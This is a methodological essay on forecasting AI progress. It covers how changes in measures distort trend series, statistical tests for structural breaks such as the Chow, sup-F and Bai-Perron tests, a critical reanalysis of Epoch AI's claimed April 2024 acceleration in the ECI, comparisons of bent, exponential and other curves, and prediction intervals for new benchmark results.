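Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score. Several leading open models were about two to six months behind at release. The best open model on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on November 4, and the lag grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared. A series that mixes lags at release with current lags would therefore show changes that don't come from the models.

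Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists open models as lagging closed ones by about 3 months in October 2025, 4 in May 2026, 7 in September and 6 to 7 in October. The first two figures describe general capability, the third comes from a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and the last is about cybersecurity, so together they don't show that the gap doubled within a year. The last figure is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compares the open model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on a version of the ECI made for cybersecurity.

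Other testers of cybersecurity found a shrinking gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro level with closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found a shorter lag in cybersecurity than in general. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but similar in cybersecurity to one from February 2026.

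The measured lag also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public data and 8 to 10 months on those with private data. A forecaster who expects a lag of three months and then reads that it is seven should therefore check which benchmarks were used for each number before suspecting a break. Theforecaster should also check whether the lag is measured in months or points. Epoch AI gave the average lag since January 2026 as four months, or 8 ECI points, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months.

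Raschka avoided one source of false changes by using a fixed version of an index, since the main version swaps its tests from time to time. Using fixed tests is harder over longer periods, because old tests saturate and weak early models score near zero on new ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis instead set the best result of each era at 100 and scored other models relative to it. This shows how far open models trail in each era, but it can't show whether the best models improved faster, because it removes their progress from one era to the next.

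### A reworded survey question

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. It originally asked about use "in producing goods or services", which was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. In November 2025 it changed the wording to "in any business function". According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses reported using AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Those figures aren't directly comparable with earlier ones, because a business that used AI only for drafting emails could now answer yes without having changed anything.

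Correcting for the change is difficult because the published results have a gap where an overlap between the old and new wordings would have been most useful. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* records that a government shutdown stopped data collection from October 1 to November 13, 2025, just before the new wording came in. Poleg keeps the two wordings as separate series and attributes the jump between them to the change in definition.

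Using only responses to the older wording, Poleg found in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 25, 2024. The new question can't explain that, since it came more than a year later. But the Census Bureau also picks a new sample of businesses every year, and it began using one on August 12, 2024, less than two weeks before the estimated change. Poleg fitted two straight lines that meet at a point, which can't represent a sudden jump. If the new sample happened to include more AI users, the fit could show this as faster growth. Poleg calls the result exploratory. A natural next step is to measure growth within the 2024–25 sample alone.

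### A checklist

1. Save a dated copy of the data with every forecast, and judge the forecast on that version as well as on the latest one.
2. Re-score old items under the new method, and choose them from the whole range. METR lists old and new horizons for seven models. The five more recent ones rose by 23% on average, while the two versions of GPT-4 fell by almost half. Retesting only recent models would have suggested that the new suite raised every score.
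3. If several things changed together, change them one at a time, as METR did with its tasks and software.
4. Splice the series if the items scored both ways differ by a steady amount. For a quantity that grows by doubling, take the average difference between the logarithms of the new and old values, and add it to the logarithms of the old series. If the difference depends on the level, as METR's does, no single correction will work, and the old items need new scores of their own. Where nothing overlaps, compare only the growth rates within each part.
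5. For record scores, repeat the analysis with the best score on fixed dates, such as the end of each quarter, so that a busy year doesn't get extra weight.
6. Repeat the test for a break on a fixed subset, such as METR's 102 unchanged tasks or the benchmarks that were in use throughout the period. Compare the size of the bend and its uncertainty with the full result. If the subset gives a clear estimate of no bend, the measure is probably responsible, but if its interval is wide enough to include both no bend and the original one, the subset is too small to decide.

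## Testing the past record for a break

After dealing with changes in the measure, the forecaster tests whether a single line still describes the whole record. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) explains that fitting separate lines to the early and late parts never increases the sum of squared residuals, because two lines can always match the single line. A better fit is therefore evidence of a break only if the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce.

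### A break on a known date

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. It applies when the forecaster has a date in mind before looking at the data, such as the day a new law took effect. The steps, as Statistics How To's *Chow Test* sets them out, are to fit one line to the whole record, fit separate lines before and after the date, and compare the sums of squared residuals:

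F = [(*S* − *S*₁ − *S*₂)/*k*] ÷ [(*S*₁ + *S*₂)/(*n* − 2*k*)].

*S* is the sum for the single line, *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sums for the two separate lines, *n* is the number of observations, and *k* is the number of coefficients in each line, which is two (a level and a slope). The first bracket is the improvement per extra coefficient, and the second is the scatter that remains. If nothing has changed, both brackets estimate the same scatter, so F is usually near 1.

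Suppose an index stands at 101, 109, 119 and 131 in years 1 to 4, and at 145, 157, 171 and 187 in years 5 to 8. The best-fitting line for the first four years rises by 10 points a year, and the one for the last four rises by 14. Each line misses each of its four values by 1 point, so *S*₁ and *S*₂ are both 4. A single line through all eight values rises by 12.4 points a year and gives *S* = 49.9. F is then (41.9/2) ÷ (8/4), or 10.5. The p-value, meaning the chance of an F at least this large if nothing has changed, is 2.6%.

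A forecaster can also require the two lines to meet, so that the record bends but doesn't jump. The bent line has only one more coefficient than the straight one, the change in slope, and the formula becomes

F = (*S* − *S*ᵦ) ÷ [*S*ᵦ/(*n* − 3)],

where *S*ᵦ is the bent line's sum. In the example, a line that bends in year 4 fits just as well as two separate lines, so F rises to 26 and the p-value falls to 0.4%. The stricter description gets more credit for the same fit.

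### Searching for the date

AI forecasters usually choose which date to test for a break by looking at a chart and noticing where it seems to bend. The ordinary p-value is then far too low, because random scatter makes almost any record seem to bend somewhere, and the forecaster has picked the place where it seems to bend most. With 13 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 49%. Tests of neighboring dates use nearly the same data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

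Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, trace the remedy to Richard Quandt, who proposed in 1960 to run the test at every possible date and keep the largest result. This is the sup-F test ("sup" is short for supremum, the upper limit of a set of values). The largest of many F values needs a higher bar than a single one, and Donald Andrews worked out how much higher in 1993. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, corrected the table with ten times as many simulations. These are the values that F exceeds 5% of the time in a long record with no break:

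| Part of the record searched | One coefficient can change | Two coefficients can change |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed date | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Middle 50% | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Middle 70% | 8.7 | 5.9 |
| Middle 80% | 9.1 | 6.1 |
| Middle 90% | 9.7 | 6.4 |

Searching the record for a break date makes a large F statistic much more likely to arise by chance. For one coefficient, an F of 7.6 has a p-value of 0.6% if the date was fixed in advance, but after a search of the middle 80% of the record, chance alone produces an F that large 10% of the time.

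Trimming means leaving out the ends of the record. It is necessary because a line through the last two or three points can fit them almost perfectly by luck, and Casini and Perron note that tests without trimming usually perform poorly on short records. However, a trimmed search can't find a break that has only just happened, which is a drawback for forecasters.

Andrews's values don't quite fit a bend in a time trend, because his theory excludes variables that keep growing, as time does. Doornik (2022) simulated this case in *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility*. For a search of the middle 80% of the record, his formulas give a 5% critical value of about 7.1 with 100 observations and 6.3 with a very long record. These are lower than Andrews's 9.1, probably because lines that bend at nearby dates are almost identical, so the search has fewer distinct chances to find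 a bend.

Researchers can also get critical values from the record itself. The US National Cancer Institute does this when it looks for bends in cancer rates, and its *Permutation Test Details* describes the method. The researcher fits a straight line, shuffles its residuals, adds them back to the line to make an artificial record, and finds the bend that best fits that record. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial records in which bending the line improves the fit at least as much as it did in the real one. This suits AI records well because it keeps the actual number of models and their uneven release dates.

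### One break in skill, none in results

A recent study of AI research ability shows how much the choice of measure can affect whether a test finds a break. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models direct experiments on eight machine-learning research tasks while a separate AI agent wrote the code. They compared each model with the best attempt by a human expert. Their main measure is a compute multiplier. A model with a multiplier of 2 matches the expert's score with half the computing.

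Jaffe and Sherburn searched for a break at an unknown date and found one on December 11, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before then and every 3 months afterward, with a p-value below 0.1%. But they also scored the same runs by how good the final result was, regardless of the computing used. On that measure they found no significant break (a p-value of 12%), and performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

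A doubling time of 3 months multiplies a quantity by 16 in a year, and one of 14.6 months multiplies it by 1.8, so a forecaster has to know which measure the forecast is about. Models may have become much quicker at reaching a good result without becoming much better at improving on it. The scoring method could also explain part of the difference. Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with whichever of three references is closest to it in release date, then convert the results to a common scale, so early and late models are compared with different references. Repeating the search with a single reference would help to check this, although the multiplier can't rank models that are very far from the reference. The p-value of 12% doesn't rule out a break in final results, because with so few models a moderate one could easily go undetected.

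### More than one break

A record may have several breaks, and searching for one at a time can miss them. If growth slows for a few years and then returns to its old rate, no single date divides the record into two clearly different parts, so a test for one break may find nothing.

For a given number of breaks, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's method chooses all the break dates together to minimize the total sum of squared residuals, subject to a minimum length for each segment. Checking every combination directly would be slow, because there are 156,849 ways to place three breaks in 100 observations. But these combinations use at most 5,050 different segments, so a computer can fit each segment once and then search for the best combination.

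To choose the number of breaks, Casini and Perron recommend starting with a double maximum test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit. A limit of five is enough for most purposes. If that test detects a break, the forecaster tests whether adding another break to one of the segments improves the fit by more than chance would, and stops adding breaks when it doesn't. Starting with this second procedure is riskier because it can stop too early, as in the example of a temporary slowdown.

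The method works best for a quantity that moves between stable levels, such as a price band, and is harder to apply to growth trends. Doornik points out that Bai and Perron's theory excludes trends, and that their usual algorithm doesn't work for lines that bend without jumping. If a trend has two bends and the forecaster fits only one, the estimated date may match neither, even in a long record. Fitting a second break is often impractical for AI because the records are so short. Dividing a record of 17 observations into three segments, for example, leaves fewer than six per segment on average.

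### AIC and BIC

Forecasters often skip the F test and compare a straight line with a bent one using an information criterion, a score that combines how badly a model fits with a penalty for its complexity. The two common ones are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a fitted line they are, up to a constant,

AIC = *n* ln(*S*/*n*) + 2*k*

BIC = *n* ln(*S*/*n*) + *k* ln *n*,

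where *k* now counts everything the forecaster estimated, including the date of the bend. Lower is better. Each extra coefficient costs 2 points under AIC and ln *n* points under BIC, which is 2.8 for 17 observations, so BIC is stricter for any record longer than seven.

Neither AIC nor BIC fully accounts for the search. With 17 observations, a bent line has a lower AIC than a straight one if F is above 3.7, and a lower BIC if F is above 5.5. Doornik's formulas only cover records of 60 or more observations. At 60, searching records with no break would produce an F above 3.7 about a quarter of the time and above 5.5 about 12% of the time. A lower AIC is therefore weak evidence of a break, and a lower BIC is only somewhat better. The size of the difference between the two lines' scores is more informative than which line has the lower score.

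### The April 2024 break in the ECI

The best-known claim of a break in AI progress comes from Epoch AI, which analyzed Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Seventeen of them set a new record, starting with DeepMind's Gopher and ending with Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates and fitted two lines that met at each one. The sum of squared residuals was smallest for April 8, 2024. The frontier gained 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterward.

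| | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two lines that meet | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI converts the AIC gap into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favor of the bend. The usual correction to AIC for short records would reduce that ratio to about 4. Epoch AI converts the BIC gap into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data are 5.7 times more probable with a bend than without one. "How much evidence is enough" explains how to turn a Bayes factor into a probability.

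The same numbers also give an F test. The bent line's AIC is 5.2 lower even after a penalty of 4 for its two extra coefficients, so its better fit alone lowered AIC by 9.2. If *S* and *S*ᵦ are the sums of squared residuals without and with the bend, then 17 × ln(*S*/*S*ᵦ) = 9.2, and *S* is 1.72 times *S*ᵦ. F is then 0.72 × 14, or about 10. Refitting the 17 scores directly gives sums of 236.8 and 138.2 and the same F.

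Epoch AI found the date April 8, 2024 by searching, so an F of 10 is weaker evidence of a break than if someone had named the date in advance, when the p-value would be 0.7%. In Andrews's table, 10 is only slightly above the 5% critical value of 9.1 and well below the 1% value of 12.6. Doornik's values for a bend give stronger evidence, with a p-value of 1.4% for 100 observations and 1.8% for 60. The p-value rises as the record gets shorter, so 2% to 5% seems a fair estimate for 17 observations, if they are independent and equally noisy.

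### Why record scores are not independent

Record scores don't meet either condition. Each record sets the score that later models must beat to enter the series. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 in May 2024, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.0 a month later, isn't in the series. If Gemini's score was too high by luck, that error affected the record until a model beat it in September. Several records also come from closely related models, such as OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro, whose scores are likely to be off in the same direction.

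Neighboring residuals from the single straight line through Epoch AI's series have a correlation of 0.47. In Doornik's simulations with a similar correlation of 0.5, an uncorrected 5%-level test for a bend gave a false alarm 41% of the time. A standard correction reduced this to 9%, and Doornik's own test, which also looks for a break in the yearly changes, reduced it to 6%.

The correlation of 0.47 is probably too high for the ECI, because fitting a straight line to a record that bends leaves long runs of residuals with the same sign. Around the bent line, the correlation is 0.23. A rough correction multiplies F by (1 − 0.23)/(1 + 0.23), which reduces it from 10 to about 6. That is below the 5% critical value of 7.1, so even this mild correlation makes the result inconclusive.

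The scores are also much noisier at the start. The first five records typically miss the bent line by 4.6 points and the other twelve by 1.6 points, and the first five account for 78% of the remaining squared error. Epoch AI had to accept models from before 2023 with as few as three benchmark scores, and it warns against relying on those models' exact values. Casini and Perron note that a change in scatter can seriously distort a test for a change in trend.

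### What the bootstrap can repair

Epoch AI also used a bootstrap. It drew 17 records at random from the 17 it had, allowing repeats, refitted both models, and did this 2,000 times. The bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of these resampled records and the lower BIC in about 80%. A separate bootstrap, which resampled the whole dataset and picked out the record scores again each time, gave 90% intervals:

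| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio (growth after divided by growth before) | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

These intervals reflect uncertainty better than ordinary ones because the bootstrap doesn't assume that residuals follow a bell curve, and it estimates the break date again in every resample. The intervals for the slopes therefore include the uncertainty about when the break happened.

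However, both bootstraps draw models one at a time, which treats them as independent, so neither accounts for the correlation between neighboring records. An average resample of the 17 records also contains only about 11 different models. The 90% success rate on AIC doesn't imply a 10% chance of a false alarm, because the resamples reuse the original points. If scatter alone had bent the original record, most resamples would be bent too. To estimate the false alarm rate, a forecaster has to generate records with no break, as in the permutation test. Shuffling residuals would remove their correlation, so for the ECI it would be better to simulate straight-line records with correlated errors and more scatter at the start.

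### How well the data fix the date

Epoch AI's interval for the date of the bend covers 17 months. The choice of date hardly affects the fit over the most likely part of that interval. Moving the bend to February 29 or May 24, 2024 raises the sum of squared residuals only from 138 to 141.

An informal reanalysis of METR's time horizons found the same problem. A bent line had the lower BIC there too, so the analyst tested how stable the bend was by refitting the line a few thousand times, each time dropping a random fifth of the frontier models. The median date for the bend was April 2024, but the middle 90% of dates ran from the beginning of 2023 to May 2024. That range understates the uncertainty because the reduced datasets share most of their points. For a well-behaved estimate, dropping a fifth of the data produces only about half the variation that new data would. Epoch AI's fit to METR's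 data put the bend in October 2024, outside that range, with growth 40% faster afterward.

The April 2024 bend that Ho and colleagues found adds little support for that date, because Epoch AI built the ECI from their method.

The ECI data are too imprecise to rule out reasoning models as the cause of the speed-up. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024, five months after the best-fitting date, and some people take this gap as a sign that something else started the speed-up. But a bend on September 12 leaves a sum of squared residuals of 159, compared with 138 for the best-fitting date, and the difference is too small to exclude the later date. Someone who had suspected reasoning models from the start could have tested September 12 alone, without correcting for a search over many dates. F would then be 6.9 and the p-value about 2%, again assuming independent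 scores.

### The old growth rate

The data are weakest before the break. GPT-4, from March 2023, is the only record between March 2022 and February 2024. Epoch AI says its conclusions don't change much if it leaves out the models from before 2023, but the bend then looks much sharper, with an F of about 40. Almost all of the evidence for that sharper bend comes from GPT-4, which scores 125.8, with a confidence interval from 114.6 to 132.7. If its true score were at the bottom of that interval, F for a bend in early 2024 would be less than 2.

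The estimate of the old growth rate also depends on Epoch AI's requirement that the two lines meet. Fitting separate lines to all 17 scores puts the best split between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which came out almost a year later:

| | Growth before | Growth after | Sum of squared residuals | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 10.9 | 10.9 | 236.8 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two lines that meet in April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 138.2 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
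| Two separate lines, split after GPT-4 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 87.0 | 37.8 | 41.9 |

The separate lines fit best on both criteria, even after the penalty for an extra coefficient. F is 11.2, compared with a 1% critical value of about 8 in Andrews's table for two coefficients. The first line reaches 127 points in March 2023, and the second starts at 127 in February 2024. In this fit, progress was fast, stopped for almost a year, and then continued at nearly the same rate as before, which is quite different from a doubling of the pace. An analyst who searches for a single bend can misread a temporary slowdown like this one.

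This version doesn't deserve much trust either. The first line depends on five models, four of which came out within 14 weeks of each other, and the 95% interval for its slope runs from 1 to 28 points a year. The old growth rate could therefore have been close to zero or well above the current one. The frontier's growth rate since early 2024 is much clearer, at 15 or 16 points a year whichever way the lines are drawn. A forecaster can use that rate for the ECI without deciding whether it was new, but showing that progress has doubled in speed requires a reliable estimate of the old rate, which these 17 scores don't provide.

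## Deciding between a sudden break and a smooth curve

The tests in the previous section compare a straight line with one that bends or jumps. If they reject the straight line, the growth rate has probably changed, but the change may have been gradual. Suppose an index gains 6 points in its first year, 8 in the next, and so on up to 20. Its values are 100, 106, 114, 124, 136, 150, 166, 184 and 204, and its growth rises steadily with no sudden break. A line that bends at the fifth value still fits far better than a straight one, with an F of 77. It puts growth at 8.7 points a year before the bend and 17.3 afterward, so an analyst who tried only those two shapes would report that the pace had suddenly doubled. If the gains keep rising at the same rate, the index reaches 250 two years after the last value, but the bent line predicts 237.

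### How far the forecasts diverge

When Epoch AI estimated the April 2024 break in the ECI, it compared the bent line only with a straight one and left smooth exponential growth for later. Fitting an exponential to the same 17 record scores gives

ECI = 83.5 + 70.8 × e^(0.25*t*),

where *t* is the number of years since November 18, 2025, the date of the last score. On this curve the growth rate rises by 28% every year, from 6.6 points a year in December 2021 to 17.7 in November 2025.

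The exponential's sum of squared residuals is 175, against 138 for the bent line and 237 for the straight one. It also has one coefficient fewer than the bent line, so the two are close on BIC (48.1 and 47.0). That difference corresponds to a Bayes factor of only 1.8 in favor of the bend, compared with 5.7 against the straight line. Both fits pass through almost the same point in November 2025, and then they separate:

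| | Bent line | Exponential | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 154.3 | 154.3 | 0.0 |
| May 2026 | 162.1 | 163.7 | 1.7 |
| November 2026 | 169.8 | 174.4 | 4.6 |
| November 2027 | 185.2 | 200.2 | 15.0 |

The gap after six months is about the size of the ordinary scatter in recent scores. After two years it is almost a full year of progress at the bent line's rate. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the two-year gap is three doublings, or a factor of eight.

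METR's data leave the same question open. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, fitted four shapes to the newer time horizon results that described the past about equally well. On average, the forecasts reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 with a constant doubling time and in November 2027 with a quadratic curve on the logarithmic scale. They reached a horizon of 125 years in July 2032 and December 2029, respectively. A curve that levels off almost never reached either horizon. The reanalysis didn't include a bent line, so Korenblit, a data science student who commented on it, fitted one that bent in early 2024. Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win" for the bent line, which received 64% of the weight when combined with a straight line to give the best predictions.

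### Expanding-window validation

A forecaster can also judge each shape by how well it would have predicted later data. In expanding-window validation, the forecaster fits each shape to the early part of the record, predicts what comes next, and notes the error. The forecaster then adds one observation, refits, and predicts again, repeating this until the end of the record.

In the example above, a straight line through the first five values predicts 143 for the sixth, which is 7 points too low. A line through the first six is 9 points too low for the seventh, and the next two predictions are 12 and 15 points too low. The root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error), the usual summary, is 11.2. A quadratic curve would have predicted every value exactly. The forecaster calculates this error for each candidate and prefers the one with the smallest. A curve so flexible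 that it follows the noise usually predicts badly, so this method doesn't need a separate penalty for complexity.

However, counting the errors overstates the evidence. If the forecaster predicts six months ahead and a new record arrives every 53 days, three or four successive fits predict each record. One unusual model can therefore count for or against a curve several times.

### When forecasts become worse than the fit

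Validation compares several curves, but a forecaster with only one model can test whether its predictions are worse than its past fit would suggest. *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2005) describes such a test. Each prediction's "surprise loss" is its loss (usually the squared error) minus the model's average loss on the data used to fit it. If the average surprise loss is too far above zero to be chance, the forecasts have broken down. The forecaster can refit the model on an expanding window, refit it on a moving window of fixed length, or leave it as it was on a chosen date.

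A fitted line's errors on new data tend to be larger than its errors on old data, even if the trend hasn't changed, because fitting minimizes the errors on the old data. Suppose observations scatter around a straight trend with a standard deviation of 2, so the average squared deviation is 4. If a forecaster fits a line to ten evenly spaced values, the squared residuals will average about 3.2, but the squared error for the next value will average about 5.9. Giacomini and Rossi offer a correction for this overfitting, but it assumes predictors that behave steadily, and time, the predictor in a trend line, keeps growing. In their simulations, the uncorrected test was reliable with at least 100 observations to fit and 100 to predict, but gave too many false alarms when only 50 were used for fitting. AI records of about 20 frontier models are too short for the formal test, but comparing new errors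 with old ones is still useful as a warning.

The test also measures something different from a break test. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, points out that a break in a model's coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasts to get worse. If the scatter around a trend doubles, forecasts get worse even though the trend is the same. If growth changes slightly while the scatter shrinks, the typical error may not change. Rossi therefore recommends testing forecasts directly and tracking their accuracy over time instead of relying on one average. For example, the Federal Reserve's forecasts of US inflation were too low during the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

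Giacomini and Rossi found that ordinary break tests detect a single permanent change in level more often than their own test does, but theirs does better when changes keep recurring. If a forecast breaks down only because the scatter has grown, the old trend line is still the best guess, but the prediction interval around it should be wider.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied expanding-window validation to four measures:

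- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from the WeirdML benchmark

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, where *t* is time and the other letters are constants:

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | *a* + *bt* for each group |
| Line with at most one bend | BIC decides whether it bends |
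| Line with a slowly rising slope | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) |

The hyperbola becomes infinite on a particular date, *t*₀. For the time horizon, Epoch AI fitted the curves to the logarithm, so an exponential means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

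Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One used every model that set a record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, either by carrying the best score forward or by drawing straight lines between records, which keeps busy periods of releases from looking like faster progress. The first predictions used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI measured errors on the next observation and over the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose the six-month error in advance as the main criterion.

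Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up compared with a straight line since 2023. On all three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. These results held for all four ways of preparing the data.

A forecast shouldn't extend the jump into the future. On the lines Epoch AI drew in September 2026, reasoning models started about 4.7 ECI points above the line for other models. A single bent line would show part of that jump as faster growth.

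On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, while recent training has focused on other kinds of work. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be easy to miss.

### What the comparison can't settle

The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that it did so suddenly. On each measure, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the separate lines, and Epoch AI says it can't pin down a precise growth rate. The six-month criterion makes it hard to tell a break from a smooth curve, because in the ECI calculation above, the break and the exponential were only 1.7 points apart after six months. Twelve months would separate them better, but the ECI test covers less than two years, so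 it has room for only one twelve-month period without overlap.

Epoch AI tested which curves were close to the best by leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time for the daily series, and checking whether the ranking changed. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 observations, beating it in one trial is enough. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test, so it doesn't give the probability that a curve is right.

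The separate lines also benefit from hindsight. By 2026, Epoch AI knew that reasoning models had turned out to be important, but a forecaster in June 2024 couldn't have fitted a line to them because none had been released. The division is also imprecise, because companies were using more computing to run models and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at about the same time.

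The three measures that sped up lean toward programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately improved their models in these areas, where reinforcement learning is easier because a computer can check the answers. A forecaster predicting performance on work that is harder to check, such as legal advice, shouldn't assume the same speed-up.

Knowing why the trend changed would help to choose between a break and a curve. A new training method that raises the pace once would produce a break followed by a straight line. Todd gives a reason to expect a curve in the time horizon in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Many people think that once AI has the planning and error-correction skills for tasks that take weeks, it should be able to handle tasks that take months. Each doubling would then come sooner than the last.

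Growth after the proposed break should also be steady if the break was real, but should keep accelerating if the trend is a smooth exponential. In Epoch AI's data, the ECI frontier rose by 14.8 points a year from the first reasoning models to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Under the exponential above, the second rate should have been about 24% higher than the first. The nearly constant rate favors a break, but only weakly, because the usual scatter of about 1 point in each score could hide an increase of that size.

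The score of 174 that Bogaart and colleagues reported for Claude Fable 5.2 instead favors the exponential. The exponential, fitted only to scores from 2025 and earlier, gives 173.8 for the model's release date, and the bent line gives 169.4. However, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that the ECI switched to a new statistical method on November 4, a week before Bogaart and colleagues' report. Until the earlier scores and the new one are on the same version of the index, a close match with either forecast could be partly luck.

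## Judging new results as they arrive

Each time a result comes out, a forecaster using a trend has to decide whether it is close enough to the forecast. Claude Fable 5.2 is a good test case because the forecast was on record before the model existed. In September 2026, Epoch AI published dated forecasts based on its ECI trend of 14 points a year, with a central value of 168.0 and a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1 for November 12. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174.

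### The interval around a straight line

A prediction interval is the band in which the next observation should fall with a stated probability if the trend holds. For a straight line it is

*ŷ* ± *t*\* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²).

Here *ŷ* is the line's value on the new date *x*, *n* is the number of past observations, *x*ᵢ are their dates and *x̄* is the average date. The scatter *s* is the square root of the sum of squared residuals divided by *n* − 2. The multiplier *t*\* sets the probability. It comes from Student's *t* distribution, which has wider tails than a bell curve because *s* is estimated from few points.

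The three terms under the root represent separate sources of error. The 1 is the new result's own scatter, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the true line. The 1/*n* is the uncertainty in the line's height. The last term is the uncertainty in the line's slope, which grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the record.

For the thirteen frontier models behind Epoch AI's line, the squared residuals add up to 14.7, so *s* is √(14.7/11), or 1.16 points. The models' average date is in early September 2025, 14 months before Fable 5.2 came out. On November 9, 2026, the three terms are 1, 0.08 and 0.41, and the square root of their sum is 1.22. Multiplying that by *s* gives a standard error of 1.41 points for the forecast. With thirteen models, *t*\* is 1.80 for a 90% interval, so the forecast is 167.9 plus or minus 2.5, or 165.4 to 170.4.

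Fable 5.2 is 6.1 points, or 4.3 standard errors, above the line. If the line still held and the errors followed a bell curve, a miss that large in either direction would have a probability of about 0.1%. Thirteen data points are too few to show whether the errors follow a bell curve that far out, so the exact probability means little, but the model is clearly outside this interval.

### When errors accumulate

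The straight-line formula assumes that a surprise today has no effect on later results. If a company finds a better training method, though, later models will probably keep the gain. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore treat progress as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ,

where *y* is the logarithm of a technology's cost, *μ* is its average yearly change and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks add up instead of fading. The forecast for *τ* years ahead is the latest value plus *τ* times the average past change. If the forecaster estimated that average from *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error is

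*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The *τ* in the last bracket comes from the new shocks, and *τ*²/*m* comes from the error in the estimated drift. The fraction before the bracket corrects for having estimated *K* as well. With 12 past changes, the bracket is 1.1 for one step ahead, 5.3 for four and 24 for twelve.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each as if from a past date. The random walk was more accurate on average than a fitted line, especially over short periods. The formula described the size of its errors well once they allowed for positively correlated shocks, meaning that a fast year tends to be followed by another fast one. Such shocks make errors grow faster still. The test also includes errors caused by real breaks in the technologies' trends.

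The same approach can be adapted to the ECI, which already behaves like a logarithm, by letting the variance of each step grow with the time between records. From September 2024 to June 2026 the average gain was 14.9 points a year, and the shocks had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over a year. These are the 90% margins under the two assumptions:

| Time after June 9, 2026 | Straight line | Random walk with drift |
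|---|---|---|
| 53 days | ±2.4 | ±3.3 |
| 6 months | ±2.6 | ±6.6 |
| 1 year | ±2.9 | ±10.4 |
| 2 years | ±3.8 | ±17.1 |

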